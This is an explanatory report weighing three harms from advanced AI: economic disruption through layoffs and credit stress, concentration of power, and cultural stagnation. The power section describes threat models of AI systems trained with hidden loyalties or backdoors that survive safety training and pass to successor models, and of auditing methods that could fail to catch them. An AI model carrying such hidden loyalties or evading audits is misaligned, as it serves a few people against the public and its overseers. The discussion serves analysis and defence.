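# Which harms from advanced AI are most likely and most tractable: economic disruption, power concentration or stagnation

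## The three harms and the measures used to compare them

Advanced AI could do great harm to a society even if humans never lost control of any AI system. It could destroy jobs and asset values faster than people can adjust, give a few people power that nobody else can check, or leave humanity comfortable while its moral and cultural life stops developing. People who take all three harms seriously still disagree about which deserves the most attention, because they expect different things of the technology and compare the harms by different measures. The most probable harm, the worst harm and the harm against which extra effort would do the most good could be three different harms.

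Suppose a company sells an AI system that can do most office work, from bookkeeping and customer service to contracts and software. It costs far less than a salary and does what the customer asks. Someone worried mainly about the economy would expect firms to buy the system and shed staff. The dismissed workers would then spend less, and other firms would lose sales and cut costs by buying the system too. Someone worried mainly about power would ask who owns the system and who gives it orders. A ministry that once needed ten thousand officials, any of whom could refuse an order or talk to a journalist, could now run on a few dozen loyal people. Someone worried mainly about stagnation would expect a slower change. Judges, teachers, voters and writers would find the system's answers usually good enough, so they would argue and decide less for themselves, and moral opinion would settle roughly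 where it stood when the developers trained the system.

### How capable and how widely used AI systems are

Forecasters disagree about when such a system will exist. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of AI that can automate most office tasks by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65 per cent, according to Jauns.lv's *2027 год может стать поворотным моментом на рынке труда*, a Latvian news report that draws on Forbes. The group revised its forecast partly because of fast progress inside companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just concluded that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can hardly check that estimate because Anthropic redacted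 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) presents the sceptical view that people who predict the end of white-collar work underrate what other people's jobs involve.

The systems available in autumn 2026 could do a large part of many office tasks but could not yet replace a competent employee. Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, tried leading models on their own recurring work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October. Newer versions of both still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, according to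 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Whole freelance projects are harder. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real commissions, Claude Fable 5 delivered work that a paying client would accept in 16.1 per cent of cases in July 2026, up from a best score of 2.5 per cent in October 2025, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) relates. Actual use lags well behind ability. The bank JPMorgan estimates that AI covers 6 per cent of US work hours, against a theoretical scope closer to two-thirds, bdnews24.com reported on 1 December in *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026). Some occupations are much further along: by Anthropic's own measure, AI use already covers about 75 per cent of computer programmers' tasks and 67 per cent of data-entry keyers', according to International Business Times Australia's *What Jobs Will AI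 Replace the Most in 2027?*

### Three threat models

A threat model describes the steps by which AI could lead to a particular serious harm. The term comes from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system and how. Spelling out the steps is useful because any of them may turn out to be false or offer a chance to intervene.

Economic disruption means large, fast losses of jobs, wages or asset values caused by AI, up to a general slump or a financial crisis. The definition includes speed because a change that workers could absorb over forty years might ruin many of them over four. JPMorgan expects AI to affect up to 24 million white-collar roles over five years if companies spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s and half of that replaces labour. That is 1.3 per cent of white-collar staff a year worldwide, but the effect would be concentrated in the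 United States, which has roughly 16 million of the roles and where the pace would be more than four times that of the manufacturing job losses of the 2000s. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios from Anthropic for the US labour market, with a headline loss of one white-collar job in five within four years.

Power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. A very rich AI company that still answers to courts, competitors and an elected government does not meet this definition. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI, describes two routes to power concentration in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). In one, AI removes the value of human labour and splits the population into a permanent underclass and an overclass that holds most of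 the wealth and political power. In the other, rulers use AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state. Barak doubts that the first route could last while the country remains a democracy, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to respond. If he is right, the second route is the main danger.

Stagnation here means that human moral and cultural capacities fail to develop, not that economic growth is slow, as economists usually use the word. An economy could double in size every few years while the people in it stopped questioning the values they had inherited. Many convictions that people now take for granted, such as the wrongness of slavery, were once minority opinions that spread through long argument. The fear is that whatever produced such changes could fail. This harm is the hardest of the three to observe because it involves no event as visible as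 an economic crash or a seizure of power.

The borders between these harms are partly a matter of choice, and that choice affects any ranking. Barak puts extreme inequality under power, while someone else might treat it as a severe form of economic disruption. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more promising than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" ranks above "global health" because malaria is an unusually good target within global health. But defining a harm broadly raises its estimated likelihood. Anyone who counts every AI-related layoff as economic disruption, but only a successful coup as power concentration, will find economic disruption far more likely. That comparison is very little help in judging which harm is the greater danger.

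### Harm without a malfunction or an attack

Most discussion of catastrophic AI risk is about AI takeover or weapons misuse. In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and end up in control. In weapons misuse, someone uses AI to build a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a devastating cyberattack. Economic disruption, power concentration and stagnation can happen without either. In the office system example, nothing malfunctions, nobody attacks anyone, and every customer gets the service they paid for.

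The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *Harms of AI* (2021) that costs such as excessive automation, lower wages, wider inequality and damage to democratic debate result from how companies and governments develop and use AI, and are not inherent in the technology. Making AI systems more reliable would therefore not remove them. Acemoglu thought regulation and a redirection of research might be necessary, and that more competition alone might not be enough. He also conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that these costs were imminent or substantial, though he was writing before the present generation of AI systems.

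Reliability can even make power concentration worse. Barak imagines a tax authority whose agents are AI systems in a data centre. Told to go after the government's political opponents, they would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. Power concentration is harder to separate from weapons misuse than from takeover, since an AI system that helps a terrorist is also following instructions. The difference is who gives them. A developer can train a model to refuse a stranger who asks for help with a pathogen, but it is much harder to build a refusal that works against the developer itself, or against a government that runs the model on its own classified network. Barak considers it hopeless to rely on a model's good character here. A model in such a setting gets too little information to determine whether it is part of a power grab, and users in sensitive posts will press for versions that refuse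 less.

Another reason to keep the risks apart is that a remedy for one can aggravate another. For example, restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties could reduce misuse but concentrate power, while giving courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens access to strong systems could do the reverse. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well. He adds a catch-all category, the "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine, and guesses that if advanced AI does turn out badly, it will probably be in this way. His guess is close to the view that the harms can't be ranked separately at all.

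### Likelihood, severity, tractability and neglectedness

Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance by 2100 call for different responses. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, based on how many people it affects, how deeply and for how long. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses the same three components to measure the size of a problem. Duration can outweigh the other two, so a slump that hurts billions of people for five years may be less severe than a milder loss that lasts for centuries.

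Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, and a less likely harm can have the higher expected harm. A harm with a 50 per cent chance and a severity of 10 units has an expected harm of 5, while one with a 5 per cent chance and a severity of 1,000 units has an expected harm of 50. For someone willing to weigh rare disasters in this way, the second harm is ten times as important even though it is a tenth as likely.

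Someone deciding where to put money or a career needs to know two more things. Tractability is how much of a risk a given amount of extra effort would remove. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into reducing it. The standard way to combine these with the size of a problem comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out by evidence and argument where resources do the most good. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a large funder in that movement, and developed it further with researchers at Oxford. It has three factors, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, solvability and neglectedness; other writers say importance for scale and tractability for solvability. The factors multiply as follows:

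> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The factors are defined this way so that the middle terms cancel. The first bracket is scale. The second is tractability, with the "given amount" of effort set at a doubling of current spending. The third is neglectedness, which is higher where spending is small because each extra dollar raises the total by a larger percentage. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying quantities. For a harm that may never happen, the calculation must also include likelihood, most simply by replacing scale with expected harm.

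The figures in this table are invented and do not describe the three AI harms. They show that each measure can rank a different harm first.

| | Harm A | Harm B | Harm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Severity, in units of harm | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of the harm that doubling the effort removes | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Present yearly spending | $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
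| Expected harm that an extra $50 million removes | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1 |

Harm A is the most likely, Harm B has the largest expected harm, and new money does the most good when spent on Harm C. In the last row, the benefit of a doubling is spread evenly over the money. This understates the value of the first dollars, because people usually take the best opportunities first.

A neglected problem is not always a good target. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two-thirds of global ill health. Very few institutes try to prevent it by addressing its causes, but this may be because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. A plausible remedy can also fail. The American programme Scared Straight took young offenders to visit prisons to deter them from crime, but it probably increased crime. 80,000 Hours cites an official estimate from Washington State that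 each dollar spent on it caused more than $200 of social harm. Tractability can therefore be negative, and harms that have not yet happened have no comparable record from which to judge it. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score.

Scale is hard to compare when the harms differ in kind. 80,000 Hours treats a 0.01 per cent cut in the risk of human extinction as equal to an extra $1 trillion of world output a year, or to 10 million years of healthy life saved annually. It calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements. In its own scores, it gives most weight to future generations, and it invites readers with other values to use their own definition of scale. Any comparison of a financial crisis with a lasting loss of freedom or of moral progress needs an exchange rate of this kind. Two people who agree on every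 probability can still rank the harms in opposite orders if they choose different rates.

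## The case for putting economic disruption first

People who put economic disruption first can set aside most of those value judgements, because their case rests mainly on likelihood and timing. Economic disruption requires only that companies cut costs when they can, which they already do. Unlike a seizure of power, it could happen without anyone intending it, and it doesn't require AI to malfunction. The harm could come within a few years if the AI Futures Project is right about how soon AI could automate most office tasks. Since most households live mainly on wages, a deep slump would hurt even people who have never used an AI system.

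The incentive shows in what executives say and do. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites this case and that of Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. Executives may credit AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, for example because they hired too many people during the pandemic, so these announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment but better evidence of what companies want to do with AI.

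Layoffs at some companies cause a slump only if the losses spread through the economy. Dismissed workers usually find other jobs, and the money the companies save is spent or invested elsewhere.

### The displacement spiral, step by step

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) is the best-known account of how economic disruption could spread. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, developed the idea with Alap Shah and published it in February 2026 as an imaginary memo dated June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has risen to 10.2 per cent over the previous two years, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and every event in it after February 2026 is invented. The firm offers it as preparation for a "left tail" risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

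The disruption starts in business software. A competent developer with an AI coding agent can copy the core of many products in weeks, so corporate customers demand discounts or build their own. Software companies also tend to charge per user, so a customer that cuts 15 per cent of its staff cancels 15 per cent of its licences. In the scenario, the companies most threatened by AI become its most eager buyers. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office procedures, responds to its losses by laying off 15 per cent of its workforce and spending the savings on AI.

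AI shopping agents next ruin middlemen who profit from customers' habits and impatience, because the software compares every price and never tires. Commissions for home buyers' agents fall from 2.5–3 per cent to under 1 per cent, and shopping agents use other payment methods to avoid the 2–3 per cent that card companies charge.

Dismissed professionals then take worse jobs. Citrini's example is a product manager who earned $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. When enough professionals make this move, they push down the wages of existing workers in those jobs. Professionals who are still employed save more in case they lose their jobs too. By Citrini's figures, the top 10 per cent of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Households draw on savings at first, so the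 damage doesn't show for two or three quarters. Then companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, buy more AI to protect their margins, and lay off more people.

Citrini claims that this loop, the displacement spiral, has "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, builders stop building until interest rates fall and construction is profitable again. In the spiral, the technology causing the layoffs keeps getting better and cheaper however weak the economy is.

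In the scenario, debt turns the recession into a financial crisis, starting with private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies. This market grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion by 2026, and some of the loans financed takeovers of software companies whose subscription income lenders expected to last. In the scenario, the customer-service software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan, and the lenders mark it down to 58 cents on the dollar. Investors in these funds cannot withdraw quickly because they have committed their money for seven to ten years. But the largest fund managers have also bought life insurers and invested savers' annuities in the same loans. When regulators require more capital against the loans, the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up, and shares crash in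 November 2027.

Mortgages come last, and they matter most because the US market is worth about $13 trillion. Lenders assume that borrowers will earn roughly what they earn now for up to thirty years. In the 2008 crisis, many loans were bad from the day the banks made them. The borrowers in Citrini's scenario have excellent credit records and paid 20 per cent deposits, but then their incomes fall. They keep up their payments by draining their savings and cutting back on almost everything else, which reduces consumer spending further. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 per cent in a year, although arrears are still well below their 2008 level. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent without a full mortgage crisis, which Citrini treats as the next danger.

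### Where the lost wages go

In one of Citrini's examples, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of that, and the other $15 million becomes profit for the company's owners or lower prices for its customers. Total demand falls, as the spiral requires, only if the suppliers, owners and customers spend less of the $30 million than the workers would have.

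Suppose the workers would have spent 90 cents of every dollar. The result then depends on the share that the new recipients spend:

| Share of the $30M that the recipients spend | Their extra spending | Change in total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $27M | none |
| 50% | $15M | −$12M |
| 0% | $0 | −$27M |

Machines buy no discretionary goods, as Citrini jokes, but their owners do buy them, and so do the people who build and power the machines. Investment is also spending, and in Citrini's scenario the biggest data-centre companies still invest $150 billion to $200 billion every quarter, which is income for chipmakers, builders and power companies. Some of this income goes abroad, and Taiwan and South Korea prosper in the scenario, so the United States could fall into a slump even if world demand held up.

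Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Flight (2026) argued that higher productivity lowers costs, which either cuts prices, so that consumers can buy more, or raises profits, which companies reinvest. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Flight argued that Citrini's scenario requires labour income to collapse and owners to spend none of their gains. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because demand already falls in the middle row of the table, not just in the bottom row, where owners spend nothing. Flight does show that Citrini cannot treat wages as lost to the economy merely because workers have lost them.

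The economist Paul Krugman makes the same point about prices in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He adds that streaming wiped out video rental stores within a few years, yet he can think of no case in which that kind of disruption caused a financial or economic crisis. He allows that AI could be an exception if the people and companies that lose from it carry heavy debts, because they might have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increase theirs. Krugman sees no evidence for this, but it is close to what Citrini describes in private credit and mortgages.

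Their disagreement is therefore largely about how many highly paid office workers have debts so large that a pay cut would force them to stop spending on almost everything else. That number matters more than the size of the mortgage market, since most borrowers could absorb some loss of income. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, gives a reason to take the danger seriously. The top fifth of US earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending and include many of the workers most exposed to AI, so losses among them would hurt both demand and credit.

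Flight's other objections concern speed. New technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, and replacing white-collar work would take vastly more computing power than companies use today. If demand for computing power pushed its price above the cost of human labour, companies would stop replacing people. JPMorgan's low estimate of current AI use at work is consistent with slow adoption. But the price of computing power would slow this replacement only while chips, electricity and efficient models are scarce, and Citrini assumes that AI gets cheaper every quarter.

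Even where demand does fall, a loop that feeds on itself need not run away. Suppose the first layoffs reduce demand by $12 million, and each dollar of lost demand leads to further automation that removes another 40 cents. The total loss is:

> $12M × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = $12M ÷ (1 − 0.4) = $20M

The economy ends up worse off than it was just after the first layoffs, but the decline stops. It would continue indefinitely only if each lost dollar led to the loss of at least one more.

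Chen, an engineer at New York University, makes a similar distinction in a formal model of workers' share of national income. If the economy creates new work for people faster than AI takes old work away, the share holds or rises. If AI takes work away somewhat faster than the economy creates it, the share settles at a lower level. If AI capability grows faster than a critical rate, the share falls to zero unless governments step in. Chen calls this a stress test rather than a forecast. The critical rate deserves little trust, because in the printed proof a stronger displacement effect makes the economy more stable, which contradicts the stated result. The distinction between a lasting loss and a runaway one is still sound, because it doesn't depend on the critical rate being correct.

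The outcome depends so heavily on assumptions about spending and adoption that *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, Bloch's companion piece to Citrini's, starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite ending.

### Why companies might not stop themselves

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to find out whether companies would hold back from layoffs if they saw that layoffs threatened everybody's sales. In the model, several identical companies sell the same product, and each decides once what share of its tasks to hand to AI. They all know exactly how layoffs affect demand. Wages are fixed, AI is cheaper than a worker, and each further task is harder to automate than the one before. Workers spend part of their pay on the product, while owners spend none of their profits on it.

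Two quantities drive the result:

> saving per automated task: s = w − c
>
> demand lost per automated task: ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of AI, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. A company that automates a task keeps the whole saving. The lost demand is spread over all N companies, so the one that caused it bears only ℓ/N. If k measures how quickly automation gets harder, the share of tasks automated is:

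> what each company chooses: (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k
>
> what would be most profitable for all of them together: (s − ℓ) ÷ k

If the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, then the saving is 0.70 and the lost demand is 0.35. With seven companies and k equal to 1, each company automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them. Workers' total income falls to about 55 per cent of its original level, compared with 76 per cent if each company automated 35 per cent. The companies still gain relative to no automation, but only about a quarter of what they would have gained at 35 per cent.

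Companies that foresee the loss of demand still automate, because each one's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A company that holds back alone still loses sales when its rivals lay off staff, and it gives up the savings. Economists call the cost that each company's layoffs impose on the others an externality. A monopolist would bear all of the lost demand and stop automating at 35 per cent, so in this model competition makes matters worse. More productive AI also makes them worse, because every company automates further to win customers from the others and none ends up gaining any. In harsher conditions, all the companies end up poorer than if none had automated. This happens, for instance, if AI is equally easy to apply to every task and workers would have spent 90 per cent of their pay on the product and recover none of their lost pay. For every 1.00 of pay, automating a task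 then saves the company 0.70 and removes 0.90 of demand, yet every company automates every task.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners spend nothing on the product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it and find that owners' spending shrinks the problem but would not remove it under realistic conditions. In their version without rising automation costs, the loss of demand disappears once owners spend a share ℓ/s of their profits on the product. With the numbers above, that share is one half, the same as workers spend. As in Citrini's example, the question is whether the people who gain spend as much as the people who lose.

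Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model of the whole economy to show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in the others. But profits and payments to AI suppliers would also reach other industries, so the net effect could go either way. Their results are also measured in money. In the basic model, companies produce the same amount whether people or AI do the work, so weaker demand only lowers prices. As Krugman says, anyone whose income has held up can then buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that, in the case of more productive AI, their measure understates gains in real consumption.

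Despite these objections, there is still a reason why voluntary restraint would fail, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation. They say they have identified a structural weakness, not an active crisis. They suggest testing for the trap by looking at profits during mass layoffs. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so a fall in profits across an industry would be a sign of the trap, while record profits would not.

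### When automation lowers wages

Workers can lose a great deal without any slump. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described it. According to Lichtenberg, Allen thinks the American and British economies have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

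Economists study such periods with task-based models. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of this approach, treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine performs. Automation takes some tasks away from people. It also makes production cheaper, so companies produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Over time the economy creates new tasks for people as well. A simple identity shows when wages fall:

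> average wage = workers' share of income × output per worker

If automation cuts workers' share of income from 60 to 48 per cent, output per worker has to rise by a quarter to keep the average wage the same. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" automation, which replaces people but is hardly more productive than they were. An AI system that answers customers slightly more cheaply than a call centre can do more damage to wages than one that makes a whole industry far more productive, as long as people still have enough other work to do.

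Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that new tasks have offset much of the damage from past automation, though less reliably in the last four decades. Citrini argues that AI breaks this pattern because every new job used to need a human. A displaced programmer cannot move into managing AI systems if AI can manage them too. This is the strongest part of Citrini's scenario, and it does not depend on what happens to mortgages.

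Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a human can. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and AI becomes able to do increasingly complex ones. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks that AI can't do, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and AI reaches it. Wages can also fall before that point if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds up the capital needed to make them productive at other tasks.

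In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo asks where wages would end up once AGI exists and computing power is plentiful. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, and wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. If computing power worth $10,000 a year could replace an accountant, employers would have little reason to pay an accountant more than that. The price comparison that Flight relies on to protect jobs therefore also limits what those jobs pay.

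In the long run Restrepo describes, output is proportional to computing power plus human labour. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. If all human work were worth one unit of computing power and the economy had 99 other units, workers would receive 1 per cent of income. They might still have jobs, since Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work may never be automated. Low unemployment would then be poor evidence that workers were doing well.

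Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the clarity of this analysis and note that it describes a world with AGI and abundant computing power. It is therefore of little use for predicting the next few years. It adds to the case for economic disruption because the harm could outlast a slump, since a labour market in which people's work has lost most of its value might not recover on its own.

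### Two routes to a market crash

Markets could crash because AI works, as in Citrini's scenario, or because it disappoints. By February 2026 investors feared both. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes how worries about an AI bubble had already set off sell-offs before Citrini's scenario contributed to another.

Companies and their lenders pay for data centres because they expect customers to spend heavily on AI. A bust would begin if customers found it less useful than they had hoped. AI companies would miss their revenue targets and cancel orders. Chipmakers and builders would then lose income, shareholders would feel poorer and spend less, and lenders would write off loans. Krugman's historical example supports this path to recession over Citrini's, since the 1990s technology boom caused a recession only when it ended.

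A crash caused by displacement would have different warning signs from an investment bust. AI companies' revenue would grow quickly before a displacement crash, while white-collar pay and consumer spending weakened. Before an investment bust, AI revenue would fall short while most office workers kept their jobs. The two could also happen together if competition forced the price of AI down so far that companies replaced many workers cheaply while data centre owners failed to earn back what they had spent, which would leave households and lenders in trouble at the same time.

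An estimate of how likely an AI-related financial crisis is should count both routes, worker displacement and an investment bust caused by disappointing technology. But evidence for one is often evidence against the other. A forecaster who expects AI to do most office work within two years should worry more about displacement and less about a bust, and a sceptic about AI should do the opposite. A bust could also put millions of people out of work, but it would not support the claim that AI is about to make human labour worthless.

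## The case for putting concentration of power first

If AI made human labour nearly worthless, workers would lose political power as well as wages. Rulers need soldiers, officials, police officers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, strike, desert or talk to a journalist. People who put power concentration first think this dependence is one of the main restraints on anyone who wants to rule without consent. AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and office staff would remove it.

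Dictatorships have always needed many people to cooperate. Barak points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that one per cent of East Germans served as informants for the Stasi, the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. The KGB, the Soviet security service, went through several purges to keep its ranks loyal. AI officials would obey whoever trained or instructed them, so nobody would need to purge them. Soldiers may also mutiny when a would-be dictator gives them unlawful orders. AI weapons might not mutiny, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*.

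A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose 1,000 people must carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody exposes it is:

> 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

If AI does most of the work and only 30 people need to know, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that they all stay silent rises to 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. This calculation overstates the protection that large numbers give, because real officials copy one another and fear punishment. East Germany kept a huge apparatus obedient for decades, but it had to recruit, pay and watch all those people, which a government with AI officials would not have to do.

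80,000 Hours makes a historical version of the argument in its introduction to an interview with Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy. It claims that democracies could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. AI that can do everything people can do might reverse this. But economic need can't fully explain democracy, since India became a democracy when most of its people were farmers who could not read.

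*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an 80,000 Hours profile updated in December 2025, describes three ways a small group could exploit the change. The group could seize control of existing institutions, become too rich for them to restrain, or interfere with other people's ability to understand what is happening and resist. Hadshar is concerned with an extreme outcome in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A new dictatorship in one large country would be a grave case of power concentration but only a step towards that outcome.

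### Seizing power with an automated workforce

A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites. Small forces can win because each army unit's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If the plotters convince the other units that the outcome is settled, they may not have to fight. This almost never works in mature democracies, but a plotter who commanded an automated army would have far fewer people to convince.

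In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors: AI systems loyal to a few leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

The simplest route to an AI-enabled coup is open loyalty to a leader. A government might train its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, perhaps because a clear chain of command seems safer in war. This could end in a coup only if the AI forces could defeat or deter the human ones and nobody outside the leader's circle could switch them off. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction platform, that gives a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. That would be only an early step towards an army that can run without people.

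Hidden loyalties would let someone who holds no office seize power. An executive or engineer at an AI company, or a foreign spy, could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving them. Governments and armies would then buy it in good faith. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass its loyalty on to them, and the people behind it could wait until the systems were in place everywhere. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic has shown that models can carry hidden triggers that survive standard safety training. But the hidden objectives researchers have planted so far are crude and easy to detect.

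People disagree about whether detection can keep up. Auditors could test a model in thousands of situations, study its inner workings, or search its training data for signs of tampering. These methods would fail if the company refused to give auditors enough access, or if its AI were so far ahead that nobody else had tools good enough to examine it.

Exclusive access matters for this reason and because it gives its holders an advantage in everything else. A few people with the best system could use it to plan, persuade or write malicious software while everyone else relied on weaker models. With a large enough lead in hacking, they could disable or take over many military systems at once. In the most extreme version, an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", one group uses superhuman strategy or a secretly built force to overpower a whole country. This would probably require an intelligence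 explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that the leading developer gets far ahead of its competitors. Hadshar admits that this scenario sounds even more like science fiction than an automated coup does.

Elected leaders could also concentrate power more slowly, with much less advanced AI. They could use it to watch opponents, enforce laws selectively and replace reluctant officials, without sending soldiers into the streets. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule also appear in democracies. These features include heavy reliance on automated decisions, large pools of combined personal data and gaps in oversight, and the systems need not be accurate or advanced. The study shows that democracies already build tools a would-be autocrat could use, but it can't show how often one will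 try.

*AI in Government* (2025) sees something like this in the plans of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, which Elon Musk unofficially led. It argues that Musk's vision of AI in government has much more to do with consolidating power than with serving the public. This is a judgement about motives, and governments also have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money. The essay also acknowledges that another administration could put the same technology to good use.

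### Growing too rich to restrain

Wealth buys less power than it might because large projects need large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An owner has to persuade these workers that the project is good, or at least acceptable. AI would weaken that constraint while moving income from workers to owners. Workers earn about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, so a company with a temporary monopoly on AI that could replace most human labour might make trillions.

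In the most ambitious version, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. If its output grows at a yearly rate g and everyone else's at r, then:

> ratio of its output to everyone else's after t years = starting ratio × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^t

A company or country that started with half of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grew by 5 per cent, would have 99 per cent of world output after about 22 years. But it would first have to reach half. Today no company's revenue reaches even 1 per cent of world output, and no country produces more than a quarter. 80,000 Hours adds that the leader would have to give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading throughout that period. These conditions make outgrowing the world the least convincing part of the economic route.

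A government could plausibly come to depend on AI companies for its income. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the tax, the government might start to serve them instead, even if it still held elections.

### The intelligence curse

Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* names this problem and compares it to the troubles of states that depend on oil. He and Rudolf Laine develop the argument at length. Suppose that educating a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the child's future taxes by $250,000. The government gains even if its leaders care nothing for children. If AI lowers the value of educated work until the extra tax is only $20,000, the government needs another reason to pay for schooling, such as public pressure or a sense of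 duty. The same applies to training, health care and much other spending that now pays for itself through people's work.

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it depends mainly on income from a natural resource. Oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. A steep rise in that share, driven by AI companies, would be an early sign of the intelligence curse.

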